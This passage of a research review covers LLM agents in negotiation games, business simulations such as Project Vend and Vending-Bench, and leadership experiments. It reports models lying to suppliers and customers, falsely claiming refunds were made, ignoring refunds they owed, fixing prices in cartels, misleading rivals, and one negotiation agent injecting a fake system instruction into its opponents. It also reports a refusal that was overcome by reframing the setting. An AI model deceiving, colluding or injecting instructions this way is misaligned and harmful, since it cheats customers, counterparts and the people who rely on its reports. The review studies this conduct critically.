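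Total value in the contract negotiations followed the same pattern. Pairs with a warmer agent created several hundred points more on average, but only because more of them reached a deal. Among completed deals, warmth made no significant difference, and dominance lowered the total by less than 20 points out of more than 4,000.

After the preliminary round, entrants saw how their agents had done. The 157 who returned for the final wrote prompts that were, on average, more dominant and less warm, which probably lowered their scores in the contract exercises.

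Style scores explained little of why some prompts worked better than others. In the chair sale, the worst agent averaged $9.80 and the best $49.13, although all of them ran on the same model, and warmth and dominance together explained about 0.2% of the variation between individual negotiations. The overall winner, "NegoMate", was told to work out its role, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation. Another strong agent, "Inject+Voss", cheated by sending opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final. According to MIT Sloan, it also falsely assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. It ranked high for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents. Because it succeeded through deception, its results are little evidence of whether firmness helps.

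The competition has the same weakness as Project Deal. Entrants wrote their own prompts, and a person who thinks of including warmth may also write better instructions in general. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes that researchers set warmth and dominance themselves, as two independent dimensions, which would remove this problem.

### Why the two results can both be right

The competition and Project Deal disagree less than they seem to. In both, tough instructions had no significant effect on how often agents made deals. There was an effect on price in the competition, but a gap of 50 points in dominance was worth only about $4 per completed chair sale, and Vaccaro and colleagues had tens of thousands of negotiations to detect it with. Project Deal had 69 people, too few to detect an effect of a dollar or two on its $20 goods.

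The instructions also differed in kind. Finalists had five days to test and rewrite theirs. The organizers then put a line before each one, telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behavior on the advice that followed. In pilot tests, agents had followed their prompts more closely with this line. A Project Deal agent got its owner's wish from a short interview, mixed in with everything else the owner had said.

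Anthropic notes some tension between its results and those of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Qian and colleagues describe an experimental marketplace in which agents with human-written prompts reached more varied outcomes than people negotiating with one another. What people write in a prompt can clearly matter a great deal, but it is unclear how much simply asking for aggression adds.

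### Assigned personalities

Researchers who assign a disagreeable personality avoid the problem of who chose which instructions. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave copies of GPT-4 Turbo a high or low level of one of five standard personality traits by listing words that described it. Two agents then had up to six rounds to agree on how to divide $100, and both got nothing if they failed.

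In games that ended in a deal, disagreeable agents facing highly agreeable opponents took an average of $67 of the $100 when they made the first offer and $59 when the opponent did. But disagreeable agents also had one of the highest failure rates, and two disagreeable agents never reached a deal with each other. When failed games are counted, the agreeable agents had the higher average payoff, even though they were easy to exploit.

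The advantage mostly disappeared when the agents divided three kinds of food that they valued differently. Agreement rose from 64% of games to 89%, and agreeable agents earned about as much per deal as disagreeable ones because they were better at finding trades that suited both sides.

The disagreeable agents drove the hardest bargains, but their messages were significantly less toxic than those of agents low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism, who wrote the most toxic ones. Hard bargaining also appears alongside polite language in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026). Two disagreeable copies of GPT-4o negotiating over a remote control reached agreement only 1% of the time, yet the seller in one of these negotiations opened by welcoming the buyer, called $50 a competitive price and invited a discussion.

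These prompts change the offers themselves. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents in a refund dispute had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), agreeable candidates in simulated job-offer talks closed 95% of deals and averaged 5,228 points, while disagreeable ones closed none and averaged 4,180.

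So these models can still refuse after assistant training, and they may even exaggerate a trait they are told to have. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared people and models in disputes between buyers and sellers. Assigning GPT-4 more agreeableness lowered its score in both roles, but people's scores had no significant link to any of their personality traits. A model given a one-word trait in its prompt seems to act out the stereotype, while a person with the same trait adapts to the situation.

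The effects of emotional instructions are less predictable. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), sellers' prices fell fastest when one side was told to be angry, but those negotiations also produced the fewest agreements, and angry buyers rarely accepted a deal. Instructions to be happy went with the smallest concessions and the most agreements.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs

With more than two parties, the effect of greed depends on which party is greedy. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated an earlier experiment in which six parties negotiate five issues in a building project. A deal succeeds if it is acceptable to at least five parties, including both that hold a veto. One of those two leads the talks and makes the final proposal. By default, the prompts ask everyone to cooperate. In the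 variants, some parties are told to maximize their own score, or one is told to prevent a deal.

| Who has different instructions | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 (earlier experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| One party without a veto is greedy | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| The leading party is greedy | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| Everyone is greedy | 50% | 15% | 26% |
| One party tries to prevent a deal | 90% | 85% | 63% |

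Each cell in the two newer columns covers 20 games, so the rise from 55% to 80% is a difference of only five games and could be chance. The fall from 85% to 15% when every copy of Qwen was greedy is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini's rate hardly changed under the same instruction, and its lone greedy party finished 13 points ahead of the group, compared with 25 for Qwen's. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the stronger model follows such instructions more fully.

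A greedy party without a veto scored higher than it had when cooperating. With the two newer models, the group still reached its deals, perhaps because the others gave way sooner. A party told to sabotage the deal mostly failed, because five votes were enough to pass it without that party. But when the saboteur's instructions named a particular victim, the victim ended up with a lower score. A greedy leader did the most harm, since it could block every proposal until it got what it wanted.

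### Aggression over a thousand rounds

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested how aggressive strategies fare when opponents meet repeatedly, unlike in a single sale. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds, turned the strategies into programs, and had the programs play. In each round, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table gives average points per round under the simplest of three prompts.

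| Pairing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 3.00 each | 2.99 each |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 and 1.55 | 1.42 and 1.41 |
| Both aggressive | 1.81 each | 1.56 each |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat their cooperative opponents, most of which retaliated, but earned about a third less than they would have by cooperating. When Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o criticize and rewrite its aggressive strategies, their score against cooperative ones rose to 2.57 points, mainly because they cooperated more.

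Strategies written with a neutral instruction played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning instilled a bias toward cooperation. But cooperating first and then copying the opponent is also a well-known, successful strategy in this game, so trying to score well might produce the same play without such a bias.

Claude occasionally refused the instruction. In one scenario the players were academics who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude often wouldn't write an aggressive strategy. It complied after the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

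### From the instruction to the price

Tone is the easiest thing to change with a prompt, but it has the weakest connection to price. The opening offer has a stronger one. Across the seven games in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), more ambitious openings had a typical correlation of 0.39 with an agent's payoff, compared with 0.18 for smaller concessions. In the supply-contract talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the quantity a buyer first proposed had a correlation of 0.91 with the quantity in the final contract. These are correlations, and an agent may open higher because it has a better position. Still, they help explain Project Deal, where most of the aggressive sellers' extra $6 went along with a higher asking price.

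Agents can also become firmer without being told to be tough. The study of seven games compared agents whose user was present with agents working alone, a comparison that *Faithful Delegates?* couldn't make. With the user present, agents made smaller concessions in six games and spread them over an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They also turned a user's preference into a hard requirement in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% when agents worked alone. Their opening offers didn't become consistently more ambitious, so the extra firmness came in the part of the negotiation less closely tied to the payoff.

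An instruction is therefore more likely to produce real firmness if it specifies actions, such as what to ask for first, what to refuse and when to leave. "Lowball at first" is an instruction of this kind, unlike "be aggressive". Some prompts mix the two. The "unyielding" seller in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, is told to refuse almost every offer and to use firm, resolute language. A model could adopt the language but still accept offers it was told to refuse. The personality experiments are a partial exception, since a few adjectives were enough to make GPT-4o hold its price, but the adjectives gave the owner no control over when it stopped holding.

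A model can hold firm and still close most deals. With no instruction about style, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) and took 73% of the surplus. It reached a deal 92% of the time, the lowest rate of any seller in the comparison. The disagreeable copies of GPT-4o lost nearly every deal because their opponents were equally stubborn.

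Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated badly. Someone writing a prompt in advance usually doesn't know how good the opponent's alternatives are, or whether the opponent's owner has also asked for a tough negotiator.

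## Running a business for profit: from easy discounts to price-fixing

An owner who puts a model in charge of a business may tell it to make a profit without saying how tough to be. In 2025, a Claude model with that goal ran a real shop and let customers talk it into discounts, gifts and sales below cost. In 2026, newer Claude models with a similar goal ran simulated vending machines, where they lied to suppliers, ignored refund requests and fixed prices with rivals. The newer models may be more ruthless, but the two settings also differed in their instructions, customers and opportunities for cheating.

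### The shop in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop under the name Claudius for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. According to its prompt, Claudius's task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers in the company's chat software. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

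The customers were Anthropic employees, and they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Claudius handed out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they were 99% of its customers. A 25% discount loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's steepest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius bought in bulk and priced below cost.

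Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant such requests. This would explain the discounts and gifts, but not all of the failures. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though an agent eager to please would have said yes. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

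Claudius also refused some requests, turning down employees who ordered sensitive items or asked how to make harmful substances. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that it had imagined a conversation about restocking, it threatened to look for another restocking service. It was soft mostly about money, and its occasional forceful messages did not improve its pricing.

### Procedures, tools and remaining weaknesses

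Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over as Claudius, which could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

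One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius, through new prompts, to research the price and delivery time before answering a product request. In the first phase, it had tended to answer with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but they were realistic. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts.

Nobody retrained the model as a shopkeeper, so much of the improvement may have come from procedures and information, which would fit the idea that the first Claudius planned badly. But Anthropic was changing the models, tools and prompts over the same period, and had added an AI chief executive, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each change helped. The employees who were its customers were also getting tired of pressing for deals.

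Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius believed it without evidence. It was also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months in advance, until another employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also fooled the agent running a machine in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the newsroom agent used up $1,000 after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

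Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is reasonable, but Project Vend did not test it. A test would have needed a base model, or a chat model with different training, to run the same shop with the same customers. Some of the mistakes also have simpler explanations. For example, a model could approve the onion contract because it overlooked an obscure law about onions.

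### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs tested models on a simulated vending business, *Vending-Bench* (2025), before the real shop opened. *Vending-Bench 2* is harder and draws on the company's experience with real machines. Each model starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year. It pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment more than ten days in a row.

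The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and moves the deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after attracting a buyer, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

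The prompt contains the same sentence about generating profits as Claudius's prompt, but emphasizes the goal more. It reads, "Your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance", and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Inc. Russia reports that in one recent series, the models knew they were writing to other AIs but not which ones, because each had a human name. They could also complain to management, which never intervened.

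### Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average balance of $8,018. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by misleading suppliers about its purchase history and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes its reasoning about another customer, who had bought an expired Snickers. The model first agreed to a refund, then considered skipping it because "every dollar matters". At the end of the year, it congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance".

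In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organized a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices up, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism adds that the model deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. The chocolate sales were ruthless but honest, since the buyers knew the price and could refuse.

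Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found much milder conduct three months later. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models, and Andon Labs found no cases of it deceiving anyone. It also earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which had lied and colluded. Most of Opus 4.8's failures had little to do with honesty, though. It often left its machine nearly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of a Coke well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped. It did much better at a lower reasoning setting, possibly because long reasoning filled its memory and made it forget more.

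Honesty could have mattered in one area, supplier negotiations. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Part of that discount may have come from Opus 4.7's lies and part from harder or better bargaining, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.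 Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, but Andon Labs found that the share of its email about coordinating was also more than twice as large.

Collusion did not make Fable 5 rich. It finished behind both opponents in the Arena, and well below Opus 4.7 when playing alone.

Claude Opus 5 followed in the summer and raised the record to $11,182. This was its average when playing alone, so price-fixing with rivals could not have contributed to it, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the figure to the competitive version. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified,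 and threatened a price war if they refused.

The 11 broken agreements are evidence of dishonesty toward rivals but not of harm to customers, who pay less when a seller secretly undercuts a cartel.

According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored those it owed refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same games, the difference is about $108 a game, roughly 1% of what Opus 5 typically earned in a year on its own. Refusing refunds was therefore a poor way to increase profit, even for a seller that cared only about its balance.

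### Models from other companies

GPT-5.6 Sol started the first cartel in those games. It proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight, matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

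Each machine can make more money in the short term by undercutting the others. Suppose three machines sell 99 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 33 bottles and makes a profit of $21.45. If one machine drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 99 bottles and makes $63.36 a day until the others match it. Each then makes $21.12, and any of them can gain by cutting another cent.

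Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared three newer models. None colluded, though Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 still refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to remove. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals, refused most refunds and made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

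The balances in this table are averages for models playing alone, and the last column describes their conduct when they had rivals.

| Model | Final balance | Lied to suppliers | Took part in price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
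| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | None found | Yes |

Lying and price-fixing don't always go together, and neither reliably comes with higher earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each played alone but beat it in the Arena, and Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) calls its tactics clean. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each played alone, but giving up cartels can't be the reason, since neither had anyone to collude with. Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by $245, and Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way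 on Opus 5's earnings.

Even the best models are far from running the business perfectly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Making money from real customers seems to be harder. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start real businesses, and the 15 it lists have made 12 sales in total and have all lost money overall. These businesses are new and have no established location, so they aren't directly comparable to the one in *Vending-Bench 2*.

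### Hard bargaining without lies

Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 a can for a soda and asked for $1.00, which is ordinary hard bargaining. When the supplier refused, Opus 5.5 wrote to a competing supplier and falsely claimed that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, which saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can, or about 26%. An honest buyer could have said that it would only switch for $1.00. The new supplier might have agreed, in which case the lie gained nothing, or held out for $1.20, in which case the lie gained 20 cents a can.

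In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. It also claimed to have bought from the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose, so misremembered prices don't count. This standard is stricter than that of the AI judge Zhu and colleagues used to count lies.

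Collusion differs from both of these. A seller can propose a price floor politely, tell its rivals the truth and keep its promise, and still break the law at its customers' expense. It doesn't have to out-bargain anyone, because its partners benefit too, so joining a cartel is poor evidence that a model is a firm negotiator. Opus 4.8, for example, negotiated weakly with suppliers but still joined cartels.

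Other models can bargain hard without lying. Andon Labs attributes the best results partly to good purchase prices, which models got by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. GPT-5.1, an older model, spent too much because it trusted suppliers too easily. It paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, and once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business.

### Why the shop and the simulation went so differently

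Some of the contrast comes from differences in opportunity. Claudius had no competing shops to fix prices with, so Project Vend doesn't show whether it would have joined a cartel. The simulation has no colleagues asking for discount codes, and its customers write only when they want a refund.

The clearest comparisons are between models in the same simulation, because the profit instruction, the rules and the simulated suppliers stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that ran the office shop, also played Vending-Bench, where it wrote in its reasoning that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." Opus 4.6, a few months newer, organized a cartel in the same simulation. A strong profit instruction and a simulated setting were not enough to make every Claude model collude, so something about the newer model must have mattered.

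Newness alone doesn't explain the behavior, however, because Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7, Fable 5 behaved worse again, Opus 5 colluded in every game, and Opus 5.5 colluded in none. Changes in how Anthropic trained each model would fit this pattern better than a steady trend. The Arena comparisons are also harder to interpret than those between models playing alone, because the rivals changed from one series to the next and a cartel needs at least two willing members.

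The problem extends beyond Claude. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models from several companies, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, in a similar simulated year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including made-up company policies against returns and a cartel that its members named the Bay Street Triumvirate. The researchers had not told the agents to cut corners, but had not forbidden it either.

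The simulation also charged agents for the text they produced, so thinking cost money. In their reasoning, the agents at first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without review. So some of the refusals were a way to save effort. Opus 5 also ignored refund emails to save money and text, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

The effect of the instruction is harder to judge. "Generate profits" leaves room for keeping customers happy, while a model that expects to be judged "solely" on its balance may conclude that nothing else counts. No published test appears to have compared one model under both wordings. The stronger wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 worked under it and never accepted an invitation to collude.

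Many of the models realized that they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 decided that price coordination was "allowed in this sim" and went ahead, but at other times it held back because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. Fable 5 also described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, which suggests that it didn't treat everything as a game.

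These quotations don't show what the models would have done if they had believed the business was real. A proper test would give the same model the same business with and without signs that it was artificial. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life and that nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

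The last difference is who the models dealt with. Claudius gave in to people who kept talking to it, while the Arena models cheated other AI agents. But Opus 5 also ignored its simulated customers, so the pattern isn't simply that models are kind to customers and ruthless to competitors. An email demanding a refund may just be easier to ignore than a colleague who keeps replying. No one has compared human and simulated customers using the same model and instructions.

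A model can be a pushover in one relationship and still cheat in another, as Opus 4.8 did. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. But when a rival undercut the cartel's agreed prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the rival would "bleed out first" in a price war.

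## Models placed in charge of others

A manager has to refuse some staff requests, set limits and stand by a judgment when staff disagree. One line in a prompt can give a chat model a leadership title, but the model may write like a boss and still approve whatever its staff ask for.

### Seymour Cash, chief executive

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper Claudius an AI manager named Seymour Cash to put more pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop it from handing out discounts and free items. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared chat channel.

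Cash sounded like a boss. In one message, it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned prices with a margin below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. The message ended, "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." In the same message, Cash was off by about $64 when it calculated how far the business was from its target.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

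A refund costs the shop more than a discount, because it returns the whole price of an item rather than part of it. As an invented example, suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $4, for a total of $140. If it then cuts discounts by 80% and triples refunds, it gives up $20 in discounts and $120 in refunds, which is still $140. Anthropic gives no dollar amounts for the real shop, but it suspects that the business started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

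The eight-to-one ratio doesn't prove that Cash was lenient. If most of the requests concerned customers whose orders had gone wrong, a strict manager might have approved most of them too. The drop in discounts may also be partly due to Claudius's better tools and prompts.

Some of Cash's other conduct is harder to defend. Cash called the illegal onion contract "Brilliant!" and drafted the terms. It also sometimes chatted with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with more aggressive prompting.

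Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A manager is likely to approve of an employee's bad idea if it would have had the same idea itself. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise, and thinks this was partly because Clothius had a clearly separate job.

Claudius didn't treat its manager's position as very secure. During the staff vote on what to name the chief executive, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Cash. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, it replied that the hire would need the CEO's approval anyway.

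### Senior experts and junior trainees

Cash had a title, targets and a veto together, so we can't tell from its record what effect the title had. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) tested titles more directly. Two models read the same film review, and each rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then learned its partner's standing, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01.

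In the main condition, one model's prompt described it as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other's described it as a "junior trainee". In another condition, both models had the same moderate standing. The table gives the share of trials in which each model deferred, with nearly 500 trials per row. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the older and weaker of the two models.

| Model A and model B | Titles (A / B) | A deferred | B deferred |
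|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy of itself | Senior / junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy of itself | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior / junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior / senior | 77% | 74% |

When identical models were paired, the senior one deferred 18 percentage points less than it did with equal standing, and the junior one deferred 15 points more. When GPT-4.1 nano was paired with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the senior title cut GPT-4.1 nano's deference from 76% to 37%, but the junior title didn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo defer more. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior title had almost no effect on either model.

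Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, which a title can't override. But when the models had equal titles or none, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one about as often as the reverse, which fits this explanation poorly. A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model, which will often give the same rating. By Barkett's definition, a model can defer only if the two initial ratings differ. The mismatched titles may have failed just because titles had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, which deferred in 74–78% of trials whatever its title.

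The models' deference depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. In a pilot, Barkett gave the models only credentials and descriptions of expertise, and the gap in deference was 6 percentage points, which could be chance. The 35-point gap between identical models appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to state whose judgment took precedence. The senior model may therefore have held its rating because it was instructed to. Wording also mattered in bargaining, where telling an agent what to refuse seemed more promising than telling it to be aggressive.

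Rating a film review is also very different from managing someone. The junior partner never argued, asked for anything or came back later, and the senior model could hold its position just by leaving its rating unchanged. The deference rate counted a shift of 0.02 the same as a complete reversal, and it doesn't show whether the senior model was right to hold its position. Both models were small or old even when Barkett ran the tests.

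### Leaders in teams of agents

In a resource game called Port of Mars, a leader has to get others to make sacrifices. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash run a settlement on Mars for nine rounds. In each round, the players talked, then divided their time between maintaining the settlement and collecting resources that could earn them points. If the settlement collapsed, everyone lost all their points. The prompts gave the players different attitudes to others, from competitive to altruistic.

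Slumbers and colleagues then named one player as leader. They changed only the prompts, so the leader had a title but no extra powers. These are the survival rates, averaged over the five players who could be leader:

| Who knew about the leader | Settlement survived |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% |
| Everyone except the leader | 67% |
| Only the leader | 67% |
| No leader named | 81% |

In the first row, groups with a recognized leader survived more often than groups where only some players knew about the leader, but only slightly more often than groups with no leader. Slumbers and colleagues see this row as a sign that a recognized leader helps a group. The paper describes 50 games per arrangement. If that is the total for all five leaders, the gap between 83% and 67% is only about eight games and could be chance.

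Groups survived more often under competitive leaders than under altruistic ones. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that self-interested leaders push others to contribute, while altruistic players already give nearly as much as they can, so they have little more to offer as leaders. In one game, a competitive leader told the others that "the Port's health comes first", then decided in its private plan to contribute "a minimal amount". This shows that a model can use the language of leadership to demand sacrifices that it doesn't make itself, but the leader's selfishness came from its prompt, so it isn't evidence of what a chat model does by default.

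Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, removed the language altogether and made the leader a set of rules. Three agents first answered a question independently. The rules then decided whether they should revise their answers, explore alternatives or stop. Kwak based the rules on three styles of leadership from management research:

- A transactional leader checks answers against a standard, asks for corrections and closes the discussion quickly.
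- A transformational leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of inquiry.
- A situational leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it when a majority forms.

Kwak tested each leadership style with three open-weight models on four sets of questions, for a total of 36 combinations. Only two combinations did significantly better than a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. Both used Llama 4 Scout on questions about contested social norms, where situational leadership got 51% right and transformational leadership got 48%. Undirected discussion got 43%, and only situational leadership clearly beat it.

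The transactional leader was the firmest of the three. It kept the agents' first majority answer in almost every case, which helped when that answer was right but meant that it almost never corrected a wrong one. The situational leader corrected about 29% of the wrong majorities on the social questions with Llama, because it kept discussion open when the agents were split.

Kwak suggests that leadership helps when the first majority is unreliable, the agents are capable of finding a better answer, and ordinary discussion wouldn't lead them to it. This is plausible, but Kwak presents it as a hypothesis because only Llama showed the benefit, and only on one set of questions. The other two models were no more accurate than Llama on the social questions, yet no leadership style helped them significantly.

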